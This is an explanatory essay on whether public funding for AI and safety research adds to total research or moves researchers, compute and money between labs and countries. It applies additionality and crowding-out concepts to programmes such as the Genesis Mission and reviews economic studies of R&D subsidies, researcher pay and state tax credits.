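# Does government funding for AI development and safety research add activity or move it between labs?

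## What it means for public money to add or relocate AI research

Governments pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI) by awarding grants, providing computing power, training students, cutting taxes for firms that do research, buying shares in companies and placing orders as customers. Some of the work they fund is new, some would have gone ahead without public money, and some has only moved, because the people and machines doing it were doing similar work somewhere else. Economists have terms for these three outcomes, which officials have used for decades to assess job schemes, business parks and housing. The terms apply to AI with a few adjustments.

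Suppose a government gives an AI lab (here, any company, university group or institute that does AI research) enough money to employ 100 researchers. A year later, the grant is paying for 100 people. How much AI research it has added to the country depends on where those people were before and what the lab would have done with its own money.

Some of the people a publicly funded lab hires will have left rival companies and universities at home, and some will have moved from abroad. Others come from physics, finance or ordinary software work, or straight from a doctorate that would have led elsewhere, and only these hires add to the number of people doing AI research in the world. A university that loses a machine-learning lecturer to the lab may fill the post with a newcomer to the field, in which case the country has gained a researcher after all. It may instead leave the post empty, or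 hire from another lab, which then has a vacancy of its own. The net gain depends on how the last vacancy in the chain is filled, if it is filled at all.

A grant can also free up money in the lab's own budget. If the lab had planned to hire 30 of the 100 researchers anyway, it no longer has to pay those 30 salaries itself and can spend the money on chips or higher pay, or distribute it to shareholders. An audit of the grant would not reveal any of this, because all 100 researchers would be properly paid in every case.

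### The terms

*Additionality* is the part of a funded activity that would not have happened without the funding. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a manual for English housing and regeneration officials, recognizes that funding can increase the amount of an activity, improve it, make it happen earlier, or bring it to a particular area or group. Timing could matter a good deal in AI. If a lab would have hired the same people eighteen months later without a grant, the grant adds the work they do in those eighteen months.

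*Deadweight* is public money spent on work that the recipient would have done anyway. In an example from the UK housing ministry's appraisal guide (MHCLG, 2025), a policy leads to 1,000 homes, but 400 of them would have been built anyway, so 400 are deadweight and 600 are additional.

*Displacement* is activity lost at unfunded labs because the funded lab took their staff, chips or customers. *Crowding out* is public money causing others to spend less on research, and *crowding in* is public money causing them to spend more. Displacement and crowding out often occur together, but not always. If a charity stops supporting university AI groups because the state now does so, that is crowding out without displacement. If a company raises salaries to keep its staff after a subsidised rival starts recruiting, its research spending rises. This looks like crowding in, although the company does no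 more research than before.

It helps to distinguish three totals: the money spent, the real inputs (researchers and hours of *compute*, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) and the results.

How far funding increases the inputs to research depends on their *supply elasticity*, the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price or wage rises by one percent. If it is low, much of a grant can end up as higher pay for people already in the field. The *incidence* of the subsidy, meaning who ends up with the benefit after prices and wages have adjusted, then falls on those people. A large number of grant applications is evidence of demand for money rather than of spare researchers, because most people able to write a proposal presumably do research for somebody already. In July 2026 the US government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications for the Genesis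 Mission, its programme for using AI in science, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Energy secretary Chris Wright, in a statement included in The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), took the response as proof that America has no shortage of talented scientists. The same month Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress how hard it was to recruit AI experts into government, as GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science* reported.

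Research inputs and results are also only loosely related. A researcher who moves from a lab with few chips to one with many may discover more, even though the field has no more researchers than before. Two newly funded teams may duplicate each other's work. *Spillovers*, knowledge from one lab's research that others use without paying for it, can improve results at labs that received no funding. Relocating research can therefore be worth funding, while some new research may have very little value.

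### Adding it up

For any of the three totals, the same sum applies:

change in total = grant − spending the recipient withdraws − activity lost elsewhere + activity induced elsewhere

All four terms must be in the same unit, whether dollars, researchers, computing hours or some measure of results. This is an accounting identity, so it is true by construction, and the disagreement is about how large the last three terms are.

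The following numbers for the 100-researcher grant are illustrative and don't come from a study. The lab would have paid for 30 of the posts itself. Of the 70 extra people it hires, 40 leave other labs in the country, 10 leave labs abroad, and 20 are new to AI research. The 50 posts left at other labs stay empty. A company that builds on the lab's published work also hires 5 people who are new to AI research.

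| Researchers (illustrative) | Counted at the lab | Counted for the country | Counted for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the grant pays for | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Posts the lab would have funded anyway | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Posts left empty elsewhere | outside the count | −40 | −50 |
| Posts induced elsewhere | outside the count | +5 | +5 |
| Change in total | 70 | 35 | 25 |

The *aggregate effect* is the change in total activity across all labs, funded and unfunded. For this grant, it is 35 researchers nationally and 25 worldwide. The rest is the *redistributive effect*, a gain at one lab, firm or country matched by a loss at another. A researcher who moves between labs in the same country doesn't change that country's total, and a move between countries changes the national totals but not the world's. The figures of 100 posts in a press release and 70 from the lab's director could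 also both be accurate.

### The official version

British officials have long worked with the same parts. The Homes and Communities Agency put them into one formula:

AI = [GI × (1 − L) × (1 − Dp) × (1 − S) × M] − [GI\* × (1 − L\*) × (1 − Dp\*) × (1 − S\*) × M\*]

"AI" here stands for net additional impact, not artificial intelligence. GI is the gross impact, such as the number of jobs at the businesses receiving support. L is leakage, the share of the benefit that goes to people outside the target area or group. Dp is displacement. S is substitution, which occurs when a firm swaps one activity or worker for a similar one to qualify for the subsidy. M is a multiplier for further activity, through local suppliers and the spending of people whose incomes rise. The starred terms describe the reference case, what would happen without the intervention, so the second bracket is the deadweight.

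In one of the agency's worked examples, a business support scheme is expected to create 500 jobs, but 80 would be created without it. Adjusting for leakage of 10 percent, displacement of 50 percent and a multiplier of 1.15 reduces the 500 to 259 and the 80 to 41. The scheme's net contribution is therefore 218 jobs, less than half of the original 500.

The government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency's guide as no longer current, but most of its terms remain in the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual that departments must follow when proposing significant public spending. Officials may no longer count the ordinary knock-on effects of public spending, which the multiplier measures, as a benefit when they compare options, because almost any spending produces them. This makes little difference for AI research, because the induced activity that matters there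 is other labs building on a grant's findings, and a multiplier for wages spent in local shops does not measure that.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats prices as fixed. The Homes and Communities Agency called the method a simplification, noted that tight labour markets might require an allowance for changing prices, and admitted that appraisers had often failed to make one. It also reserved the analysis of crowding in and crowding out for very large interventions. That is sensible for a business park, but AI research is a small, specialised market, and a grant that is trivial for the national economy may still be large enough to affect salaries within it. An appraiser also can't safely borrow a displacement rate from elsewhere, because the official benchmarks in the UK government's *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* come from more than 280 evaluations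 of regeneration and economic development schemes.

### Where to draw the boundary

The agency's guide also gives an example of how much the result depends on the area studied. A public scheme leads to 50 homes on a site where private builders would have put up 20, so 30 are additional at the site. Across the wider target area, only 21 are additional, because 30 percent of any building on the site comes at the expense of building nearby.

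The UK government limits its appraisals to effects on UK residents. A scheme that brings a researcher from Toronto to London can therefore count as a gain, while Toronto's loss normally goes unrecorded. This rule is reasonable for a national treasury but less useful to someone who wants to know whether subsidies speed up AI as a whole.

Whether funding adds activity also depends on which kinds of work are counted. The Green Book requires officials to normally assume what it calls full displacement of jobs, meaning that whoever fills a new post has left another one somewhere in the economy. It also discusses a government loan that keeps a business open. The business goes on producing, but with workers and premises that other, perhaps more productive, firms might have used. If job displacement is full, a grant for 100 AI researchers adds nobody to the national workforce, but it may still add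 many people to AI research if they leave banks and games studios to do it.

Funding can also move researchers between kinds of AI research. *Safety research* aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the goals people intend), evaluation and security. *Capabilities research* aims to make AI systems able to do more. When someone moves from capabilities to safety research, safety research grows while the total amount of AI research stays the same. That may be the aim of a funder such as the UK's Alignment Project, a public programme of alignment grants.

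### How governments pay

A funder giving a *grant* for a named project can at least ask what the applicant would otherwise do. *Compute* is a grant in kind, as when the Genesis Mission offers researchers the Department of Energy's supercomputers through a shared platform. If the machines were already busy, giving hours to one team makes another wait, and total computing rises only when somebody builds more capacity.

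*Training* directly increases the number of newcomers, though slowly. In October 2026 the US government announced a $100 million fellowship for accelerated doctoral programmes that combine AI with science and engineering (IANS, *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*).

With *tax relief*, the firm chooses the project. The relief usually covers research the firm had already planned as well as research it adds, so deadweight is hard to avoid. With *equity*, the state buys a share of a company that a private investor might have bought instead. UKIB, Britain's state-owned infrastructure bank, addressed this risk by making additionality a condition of its investments and looking for places where private finance was scarce. With *procurement*, the state is a customer. The UK government tells appraisers to assume in general that buying from a particular industry has no effect on national labour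 productivity.

### The size of the sums

Public money is a small part of what goes into AI. The US government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A national commission had recommended in 2021 that this funding reach $16 billion by that year. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

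The two figures are not closely comparable because they cover different years, private investment pays for much besides research, and the public figure leaves out the armed forces. Still, private investment is about 33 times the public figure, so a 3 percent change in it, in either direction, would be about as large as the entire federal sum. Even a small private response to public money could therefore matter more than the money itself, and it would be very hard to detect in a total that has been growing rapidly for other reasons.

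The largest recent American pledge shows how hard it can be to tell how much grant money is new, even before any researchers are hired. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies, but did not state how much of this was new. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the same day, Kratsios told a House of Representatives committee that the money would come out of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the government was holding up, he said he wasn't aware of the details.

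If that account is right, the pledge is mostly a transfer. AI-based science gains, other federally funded science loses, and the total for both shrinks. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes the pledge as part of a push to steer federal science funding, which is consistent with that account. The $5 billion also can't simply be added to the $3.3 billion, because much of it will pay for cancer biology, materials science or grid modelling that uses AI, and the commitments probably cover more than one year. Skinner, writing for the science-policy organisation SSTI, puts the defence department's contribution to the same research challenges at over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

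Private partners have offered substantial support on top of the public money. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in partner commitments in July, and 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing resources and technology support in October. IANS put Nvidia's share at $1 billion, AMD's at $500 million and OpenAI's at $200 million. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) contrasted these pledges with the administration's continuing cuts to research on chronic disease and climate change.

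The pledges could be crowding in, with a public programme drawing out private resources worth nearly half its own budget. They could also be hardware and credits that the companies would have given to scientists anyway, or machine time that other customers will now go without. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that AI's demand for scarce engineers, capital and electricity doesn't by itself prove that it crowds out anything more valuable. Similarly, a pledge doesn't prove crowding in. Settling the question would require knowing what Nvidia would have done with a billion dollars' worth of computing if the government had never asked for it.

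## The case that public money adds research

Economists have spent decades trying to estimate what companies in industries other than AI would have done without public money, which nobody can observe. Many conclude that public funding adds research and that private firms respond by spending more of their own money.

Supporters of public funding argue first that firms left alone do too little research and development (R&D). A firm that pays for a discovery rarely keeps the whole benefit, because competitors can read its patents, copy its products and hire its staff. So it will turn down some projects that would be worth more to society than they cost. The problem is greatest in basic research, whose findings may help many people who never pay for them. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, put average private spending on basic research in the postwar United States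 at 0.14 percent of GDP, against 0.97 percent on development. Government spending on basic research averaged 0.23 percent.

Studies that trace who benefits from publicly funded research support this argument. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025), a survey of the evidence, cites work by Myers and Lanahan on small American firms with research grants from the Department of Energy. Judging by patents, those firms captured only 25 to 50 percent of the value of what they produced. In medicine, about 7 percent of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) led directly to a patent within 15 years, but about 33 percent were indirectly linked to one through a citation.

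Raising money is the other difficulty. An inventor knows more about an early idea than any investor does, and half-finished research makes poor collateral, so some good projects never find a backer. A grant can pay for the experiment that shows whether the idea works, and private investors can take over if it does. Public money can also pay for a laboratory or for a scientist to learn a technique. A firm can then use the laboratory or the technique in its own projects that would otherwise have cost too much.

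Even so, total research might not rise, because the government and private firms may compete for the same engineers. Determining which effect is larger requires data.

### Evidence from defence spending

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. They estimated how the R&D that firms pay for themselves responds to the R&D that governments paid firms to do a year earlier. In simplified form, their equation is:

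ln(private R&D this year) = α × ln(public R&D last year) + controls

Here α is the percentage change in private R&D when public R&D rises by one percent. Public money crowds out private R&D if α is negative and crowds it in if α is positive. If α is zero, private spending stays the same, so total R&D rises by exactly the amount of public money. The controls remove permanent differences between industries in different countries and shocks that hit an industry in every country in the same year.

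A simple comparison could still mislead, because governments choose which industries to support. Public money will appear to reduce private research if it goes to declining industries, and to increase it if it goes to industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in military research budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks and have little to do with an industry's prospects. American defence R&D rose from 0.45 to 0.60 percent of GDP between 2001 and 2004, after the 9/11 attacks, and Japan began a surveillance satellite programme in response to North Korean missile tests. These changes affect industries very unevenly, since aerospace, for example, always depends on defence money far more than textiles do.

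They turned this into a prediction for each industry:

predicted defence R&D = the industry's typical share of defence R&D × the country's total defence R&D

The shares used in the prediction come from American and French data because each country's own allocations might reflect local lobbying or local booms. Economists call such a prediction an *instrumental variable*, a source of change in the suspected cause that should affect the outcome only through that cause. Moretti and colleagues use only the part of public funding that moves with the prediction.

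A military build-up also promises future orders for aircraft and missiles, and firms might do more research to win those orders even if the government paid for none of it. Moretti and colleagues tested this by checking whether military wages or defence purchases other than R&D were related to private R&D. They found no detectable relationship for either, although they concede that they can't completely rule out an effect from expected orders.

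On average, a 10 percent increase in public R&D led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in private R&D in the same industry the following year. A simple comparison, without the defence method, gives only 1.3 percent. The estimates may differ because governments tend to help industries that are doing badly, but errors in the data could also explain the gap.

The same percentage estimate implies different returns per dollar, depending on how much of an industry's research the government pays for. In the average industry in the sample, private firms spent over 11 times as much on R&D as governments gave them, so the preferred estimate implies that one public dollar brings in six private dollars. In American aerospace, where the government paid for a much larger share of the research, the same estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 brought in $1.9 billion of private R&D, or about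 64 cents per dollar.

An analysis of a second dataset, which covers more than 12,000 French firms between 1980 and 2015, compares each firm before and after it receives a subsidy. It found that 10 percent more public funding led to 1.2 percent more private R&D, or about 85 cents of private R&D for each public euro. This estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

The effect across whole French industries was larger, at about 3.5 percent. This is some evidence against displacement, because the industry-wide effect should have been smaller than the effect on subsidised firms if those firms had mainly taken staff and projects from their rivals. The evidence isn't strong, because the industry-wide effect is the smaller of the two when Moretti and colleagues look at defence subsidies alone. The industry-wide figure also doesn't count any engineers that other industries lost.

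### Jobs, wages and other countries

Higher spending can simply mean higher pay, as the economist Austan Goolsbee warned in 1998, so Moretti and colleagues also looked at staff numbers and wages. Their best evidence that the money added staff comes from French industries, where 10 percent more public funding led to 3.9 percent more R&D staff, while average pay barely changed.

The results for the OECD as a whole are less clear. In the simple comparison, a 10 percent rise in public funding is associated with 1 percent more R&D staff and 0.7 percent higher pay, which suggests that a substantial part of the money went to higher wages. The estimates based on defence spending are too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out. Moretti and colleagues also suggest that some of the extra researchers came from other industries or from abroad.

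Moretti and colleagues found that private R&D in a country tended to be higher when public R&D in similar countries was higher. They grouped countries in five ways, for example by distance or by the similarity of their patents, and the pattern held for four of the five. When the American government pays for more chemical research, German chemical firms tend to do more of their own. If subsidies mostly attracted research from abroad, private R&D in other countries should fall when one government spends more.

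By contrast, when firms in technologically similar countries increased their own R&D spending, firms at home cut theirs. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public R&D may differ because governments require recipients to publish their findings or fund more basic work, either of which would give foreign firms something to build on. They didn't apply the defence method to foreign funding, so their cross-border results are less certain than their domestic ones. They estimate that the American build-up after 9/11 reduced R&D in other OECD countries by an average of only 0.02 percent.

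### Grants to small firms

Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of Department of Energy grants to small businesses is a more direct test of the claim that investors can't judge early ideas. She compared firms that won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. These firms should be about equally promising, so if the winners do much better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens's summary, winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and significantly increased its patenting.

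A grant might attract investors by paying for useful work, or because they treat it as an official seal of approval. Only paying for work adds research directly. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, describes a study by Santoleri and others of European grants to small and medium-sized firms that could separate the two effects. The firms that received money patented more and attracted more private funding, but the seal of approval alone made no difference to performance. Howell's later work with Brown found that Department of Energy grants increased employment and revenue at small firms, with some of the money going to higher pay for existing staff. Howell and Brown argue that pay rose because firms short of cash had been underpaying these employees.

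Comparing grant winners with near-winners can overstate how much grants add to total funding. Suppose an investor has money for one energy start-up and, because of the grant, picks the winner over the runner-up it would otherwise have backed. The comparison would suggest that the grant had a large effect, even though the two firms together raised no more from investors than they would have without it.

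### Evidence from national totals

A national total avoids this problem, because a gain at one American firm and an equal loss at another cancel out. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore studied the whole US economy from 1948 to 2021. They used the legislative record to work out why Congress had made each significant postwar change to the research budgets of the defence and energy departments, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. They kept the changes that were largely unexpected and unrelated to the state of the economy, then followed productivity for up to 15 years after each one.

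Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the output that businesses produce beyond what their labour and capital would explain. A rise in non-defence funding large enough to increase the government's accumulated stock of R&D by 1 percent eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Most of the gain took at least eight years to appear. The numbers of researchers, science and engineering doctorates, patents and technology publications also rose.

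Some of the productivity gain came from schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built in the same years. After removing the effect of this construction, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that non-defence research had a social return of 140 to 210 percent. At that return, an extra dollar in the stock of public research raises annual output by $1.40 to $2.10, before allowing for old research losing value. The return is social because it includes gains to firms that received no grant.

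These returns are very high, and there are reasons for caution. A December 2023 draft by Fieldhouse and Mertens put the range at 150 to 300 percent, so the upper end has already fallen a long way. Their 2025 survey compares their result with other economists' estimates of the return to private R&D (55 percent) and to all R&D (67 percent). If those estimates are right, a simple weighted average implies that government research as a whole returns 81 percent, which would still be excellent. But if non-defence research returns 171 percent, defence research would have to return only about 10 percent for the return to all R&D to be 67 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens stress that these calculations are rough.

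NASA received most of the extra money that followed an increase in non-defence funding. Kantor and Whalley studied the moon programme county by county and found no lasting local gains in productivity. Their method would miss benefits that spread nationally or came from NASA's own laboratories, so their result doesn't refute the national estimate. But that estimate is an average, and some of the spending may have raised productivity less than the rest.

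The two main studies also differ on how private firms respond. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that private R&D rose only slightly after non-defence funding increased. It rose more after defence funding increased, but that rise later reversed, and they found no lasting productivity gain from defence research within 15 years. Moretti and colleagues measured private spending one year later, so they may have measured part of a temporary rise. The high social return to non-defence research comes mainly from the publicly funded research itself, much of it at universities and government agencies, and from what businesses later do with it, so it doesn't depend on a large increase in private R&D.

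A national series leaves out losses abroad. It also measures research's effect on the economy, not the amount of research, so making better use of the same scientists would look much like adding new ones.

### When subsidies add nothing

Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, report that about 40 to 45 percent of published estimates show either no additional business R&D or crowding out. This seriously weakens the claim that subsidies work as a rule, but the figure combines two different findings. In García-Quevedo's review, which they cite, 38 of 74 studies found additional R&D, 17 found crowding out and 19 found no statistically significant effect. A study with few firms can easily miss a real effect. And if a study counts only firms' spending from their own funds, a true effect of zero still means that total research spending rises by the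 full value of the subsidy.

Ugur and Trushin then examined which firms account for the failures, using data on 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012. They reweighted the unsubsidized firms to closely resemble the subsidized ones as a group, then compared R&D spending. Subsidies increased R&D at small firms, young firms and firms that did little research relative to their industry. They had no significant effect at large, old or research-intensive firms, which received more than 85 percent of the money.

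Their explanation is that successful research companies already do most of the R&D that would be profitable for them. A subsidy to such a company can mostly pay for research it would have done anyway, and the official who awards the subsidy can't easily detect this. Choosing the strongest applicants may even make the problem worse.

Subsidies also increased applied research and development more than basic research, and they had less effect in economic crises. This is a problem for the market-failure argument for public support, which is strongest where British firms responded least. Ugur and Trushin think that firms find the returns to basic research too uncertain even with a subsidy. Other studies disagree about which type of research responds more, and some find that basic research does.

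Defenders of public research reasonably reply that a government can pay universities and public laboratories to do basic research, as American non-defence agencies largely do, rather than persuade companies to do it. The British results are a reason to be careful with subsidies to big companies, but they provide little evidence about grants to a university physics department.

The British comparison may also be biased in ways that are hard to check. Reweighting adjusts for differences that appear in the data, such as size and age, but not for a firm's private knowledge of its plans. If officials favoured companies whose research was about to decline, the subsidies would look less effective than they were. Correcting more carefully for how governments choose recipients doesn't always move the estimate in the same direction. Moretti and colleagues found a larger effect after their correction,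 but two of the reviews that Ugur and Trushin discuss found that more careful methods tend to give smaller ones.

The finding about small firms also does not hold in every study. A meta-analysis by Dimos and Pugh of 660 estimates from 52 studies found less additionality in studies of small firms and of high-technology firms. In the French data, small firms also seemed to respond less than large ones, though Moretti and colleagues considered those estimates too imprecise to be conclusive.

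### The balance in 2026

In his August 2026 review of about 20 years of research on subsidies and tax relief, Fornaro concludes that both usually raise total R&D rather than replacing private money with public money. He is less certain about their effect on patents and least certain about productivity, where gains can take many years to appear. Business Finland, a public agency that funds company R&D, paid for the project behind the review, but Fornaro reports many unfavourable results, including some of his own. In a study of Finnish grants, he and his co-authors found lasting increases in R&D spending and research staff but no significant gain in labour productivity.

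Several of the other studies he covers suggest that measuring spending makes public funding look more effective than it is. Wolff and Reinthaler found that subsidies in OECD countries raised R&D spending substantially but R&D employment by less, which may mean that researchers' pay went up. Chen and others found that Chinese firms responded to tax incentives partly by relabelling ordinary expenses as research. Takalo and others calculated that, once application costs are included, direct subsidies in Finland left society worse off, while tax credits left it better off. One of the most encouraging cases is Brazil's network of public agricultural research centres, which added research on local soils and crops without crowding out work at other institutions.

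Publication bias also makes subsidies look more effective than they are, because journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. When Dimos and Pugh allowed for this, they could still reject crowding out, but they found little additional private spending. For an ordinary research subsidy, it seems sensible to start by assuming that most of the money adds research at the firm that receives it, and that the firm adds little or no extra money of its own.

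### Applying the evidence to AI

AI differs from most of these cases in how much private money it already has, about 33 times the federal sum in the American figures given earlier. If the main OECD estimate applied to those figures, one extra public dollar would bring in about 17 private dollars. That is hard to believe, and it results almost entirely from the ratio of 33, since the same estimate implies 64 cents per public dollar in aerospace. The estimate is a percentage relationship from industries where public money made up a larger share of research, and it may not hold when that share is tiny.

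The argument about scarce finance is weak for the leading AI companies, which can raise billions of dollars from investors. Because they are large and do a lot of research, they are more like the British firms that took subsidies and did no additional R&D than like an energy start-up looking for its first backer. The argument still applies to a university group that can't afford enough computing power. It applies particularly well to safety research that would help every lab, since no single lab has much reason to pay for work that benefits its competitors equally.

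Spillovers depend on people outside the funded lab being able to learn what it found. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as one possible reason for the poor results of defence research. A grant to an AI company that keeps its methods confidential could have the same problem, even if all the research it paid for were new. National productivity figures won't show soon whether it does, because the gains from earlier public research took eight years or more to appear and much AI spending is more recent than that.

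The best evidence that subsidies increase the number of researchers comes from French industries that could hire more of them without raising salaries much. AI labs may not be able to do that.

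## The case that public money relocates research

A government can fund a new laboratory within months, but training people to work in it takes years. Until new people are trained, the laboratory has to offer more money to recruit people who already have the skills, most of whom already work in research. Their current employers can either match the offer and pay more for the same work, or lose them and do less research. Either way, the field does about as much research as before, and much of the public money goes to higher pay.

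Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reduced the argument to a short equation about American science:

E = N × w

Here E is spending on R&D, N is the number of scientists and engineers doing it, and w is their average pay. If N can't rise, any increase in E must raise w. A tax credit may well persuade one firm to hire more scientists, but all firms can't do so at once if there are no more scientists to hire. Romer calculated that raising American R&D by 1 percent of GDP, then about $100 billion, would take roughly 500,000 more workers. He thought policymakers had never seriously asked where these people would come from.

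Romer points out that this problem is separate from deadweight. Even if a subsidy makes firms want to do much more research and spend a lot of their own money on it, they may only bid up researchers' salaries.

### How many of the posts add a researcher

A completely fixed supply is the extreme case. To see what happens in less extreme cases, suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 9,000 in private labs and 1,000 in publicly funded posts. The government then funds 100 more posts. Pay across the field has to rise by some percentage, x, to fill them.

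Higher pay attracts new researchers. If the supply elasticity is e, a pay rise of x percent increases the number of researchers in the field by e·x percent.

Higher pay also leads private labs to cut posts. Let d be their demand elasticity, the percentage fall in the number of researchers they employ when pay rises by 1 percent. A pay rise of x percent then leads them to release d·x percent of their researchers. Since private labs employ a share s of all researchers (0.9 in this example), they release s·d·x percent of the total.

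The 100 new posts are 1 percent of the field, and they are all full once the newcomers and the released researchers together make up that 1 percent:

e·x + s·d·x = 1

So pay rises by x = 1/(e + s·d) percent. Newcomers account for e·x of the 1 percent, which gives the result:

share of new posts that add a researcher = e/(e + s·d)

The table shows the outcome for three supply elasticities when d is 1.

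| Supply elasticity (e) | Rise in pay | Newcomers | Researchers lost by private labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 36 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 69 | 31 |

These pay rises are small because the programme is small, and an economist looking at salaries would probably miss them. The private losses would be just as hard to find in spending data. When d is 1, private labs cut staff by the same percentage as pay goes up, so their total salary bill stays the same. A study of private R&D spending would show no crowding out, even in the top row, where private labs have lost 100 researchers. Counts of research staff are therefore better evidence than spending.

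The result also depends heavily on how much private labs want to keep their researchers. If d is 0.3 instead of 1 and e is 0.5, newcomers fill about 65 of the posts instead of 36, but every employer has to pay researchers 1.3 percent more.

The formula assumes that the funded lab would not have created any of the 100 posts itself and that existing public posts survive the rise in pay. It assumes that researchers are interchangeable, but a programme that needs a rare speciality hires from a much smaller field, where supply may hardly respond to pay. The formula also leaves out spillovers. If the new lab's discoveries made private research more profitable, private labs would want more researchers at any given pay and would lose fewer posts.

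### Pay during the 1980s defence build-up

If researchers are scarce, their pay should go up when the government spends more on research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. He notes that most R&D spending is salaries and that the supply of R&D workers responds little to pay.

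Federal R&D spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee estimates, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalistic account of the study, also lists mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those who gained. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not gain. This is roughly the pattern to expect if military research money raised pay, since a general boom in engineering would have helped civil engineers too.

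Some of the rise in these engineers' pay may have come from military orders, because companies that make aircraft and missiles also employ many of them in production. Salaries also don't always rise. In the French industries that Moretti and colleagues studied, public funding increased research staff while average pay barely changed.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they count higher pay as more research. Correcting for this would reduce an estimated 10 percent increase in research to between 6.7 and 7.7 percent, so most of the effect would remain. Goolsbee also argued that firms without federal support have to pay the higher wages too, so government funding directly crowds out some of their research.

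### Tax credits in the American states

Research can also move because companies choose where to do it. In 1982 Minnesota introduced a tax credit for research, and 32 states had one by 2006. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), Wilson asked whether these credits increased research within a state and how much of any increase came from other states.

He used figures on company-funded R&D in each state from 1981 to 2004. For each state and year he calculated the after-tax cost of doing research, which depends on tax credits, corporate tax rates, interest rates and how quickly research goes out of date. He also calculated an average cost for other states, giving more weight to those nearby. In simplified form, his equation is:

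ln(R&D in the state) = −a × ln(cost in the state) + b × ln(cost in other states) + controls

If b is positive, research leaves a state when R&D becomes cheaper in other states. The controls include the state's output, its earlier R&D and any permanent differences between states. Since R&D takes time to adjust, Wilson worked out the long-run response as well as the immediate one.

Wilson found that, in the long run, a state's R&D rose by about 2.5 percent when its own cost of R&D fell by 1 percent, and dropped by about the same amount when the cost in other states fell by 1 percent. Raising a state's effective tax credit by one percentage point brought it 3 to 4 percent more R&D, but nearly all of this came at the expense of other states. He called the competition between states nearly a zero-sum game. He got similar results when he gave more weight to states with similar patents or industries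 instead of nearby ones.

Wilson's evidence that other states lose R&D is stronger than his evidence that the national total stays the same. His main estimates remove the effect of anything that hit all states in the same year, such as a recession or a change in federal tax law. With the five nearest states as the comparison, the two elasticities add up to +1.1, with a margin of error from about −2.2 to +4.5. At the lower end, a 1 percent cut in costs everywhere would raise national R&D by 2.2 percent, which is far from zero-sum. Wilson gets a precise estimate of the total only when he replaces the yearly adjustment with a steady trend and figures for national output and interest rates. That estimate is +0.2, with a margin of error from about −0.4 to +0.9, but national events that coincided with changes in state taxes could more easily distort it.

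A shortage of researchers wouldn't explain Wilson's net effect of zero, either. If the number of researchers were fixed and every state cut the cost of research, researchers' pay would rise, and so would R&D spending, which is what Wilson measured. His result fits better with companies that have a set research budget and spend it wherever the tax treatment is best.

States may also introduce credits because of how they expect their economies to perform. *Tax Policy Endogeneity* (Chang, 2012) gives the example of California in 1993, when unemployment was high and Governor Pete Wilson asked the legislature for a larger research credit to create jobs. If a credit prevents an expected slump, R&D stays level and the credit appears to have had no effect.

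Chang therefore used only changes in state incentives that came from federal law. A new federal rule affects states differently depending on their existing tax codes, and Congress doesn't set it in response to any one state's prospects. In 21 states with a lot of R&D, a 1 percent increase in incentives measured this way raised R&D by about 2 percent. When Chang included changes that states had chosen for themselves, the figure was only 0.5 percent.

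Wilson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that tax changes usually take effect some time after legislators pass them, so this year's R&D is unlikely to affect this year's credit, and he got very similar results using the previous year's costs. That answers the concern that legislators raise credits in response to a slump, but not that they raise them because they expect one. Such expectations could also distort his estimate of how much research moves. If neighbouring states all raise their credits because they expect a regional downturn, and R&D then falls across the region, each state will appear to have lost research to the others. Chang's results don't show how large this error is, because his main estimates measure how a state's R&D responds to its own incentives, not how much R&D the state draws from other states.

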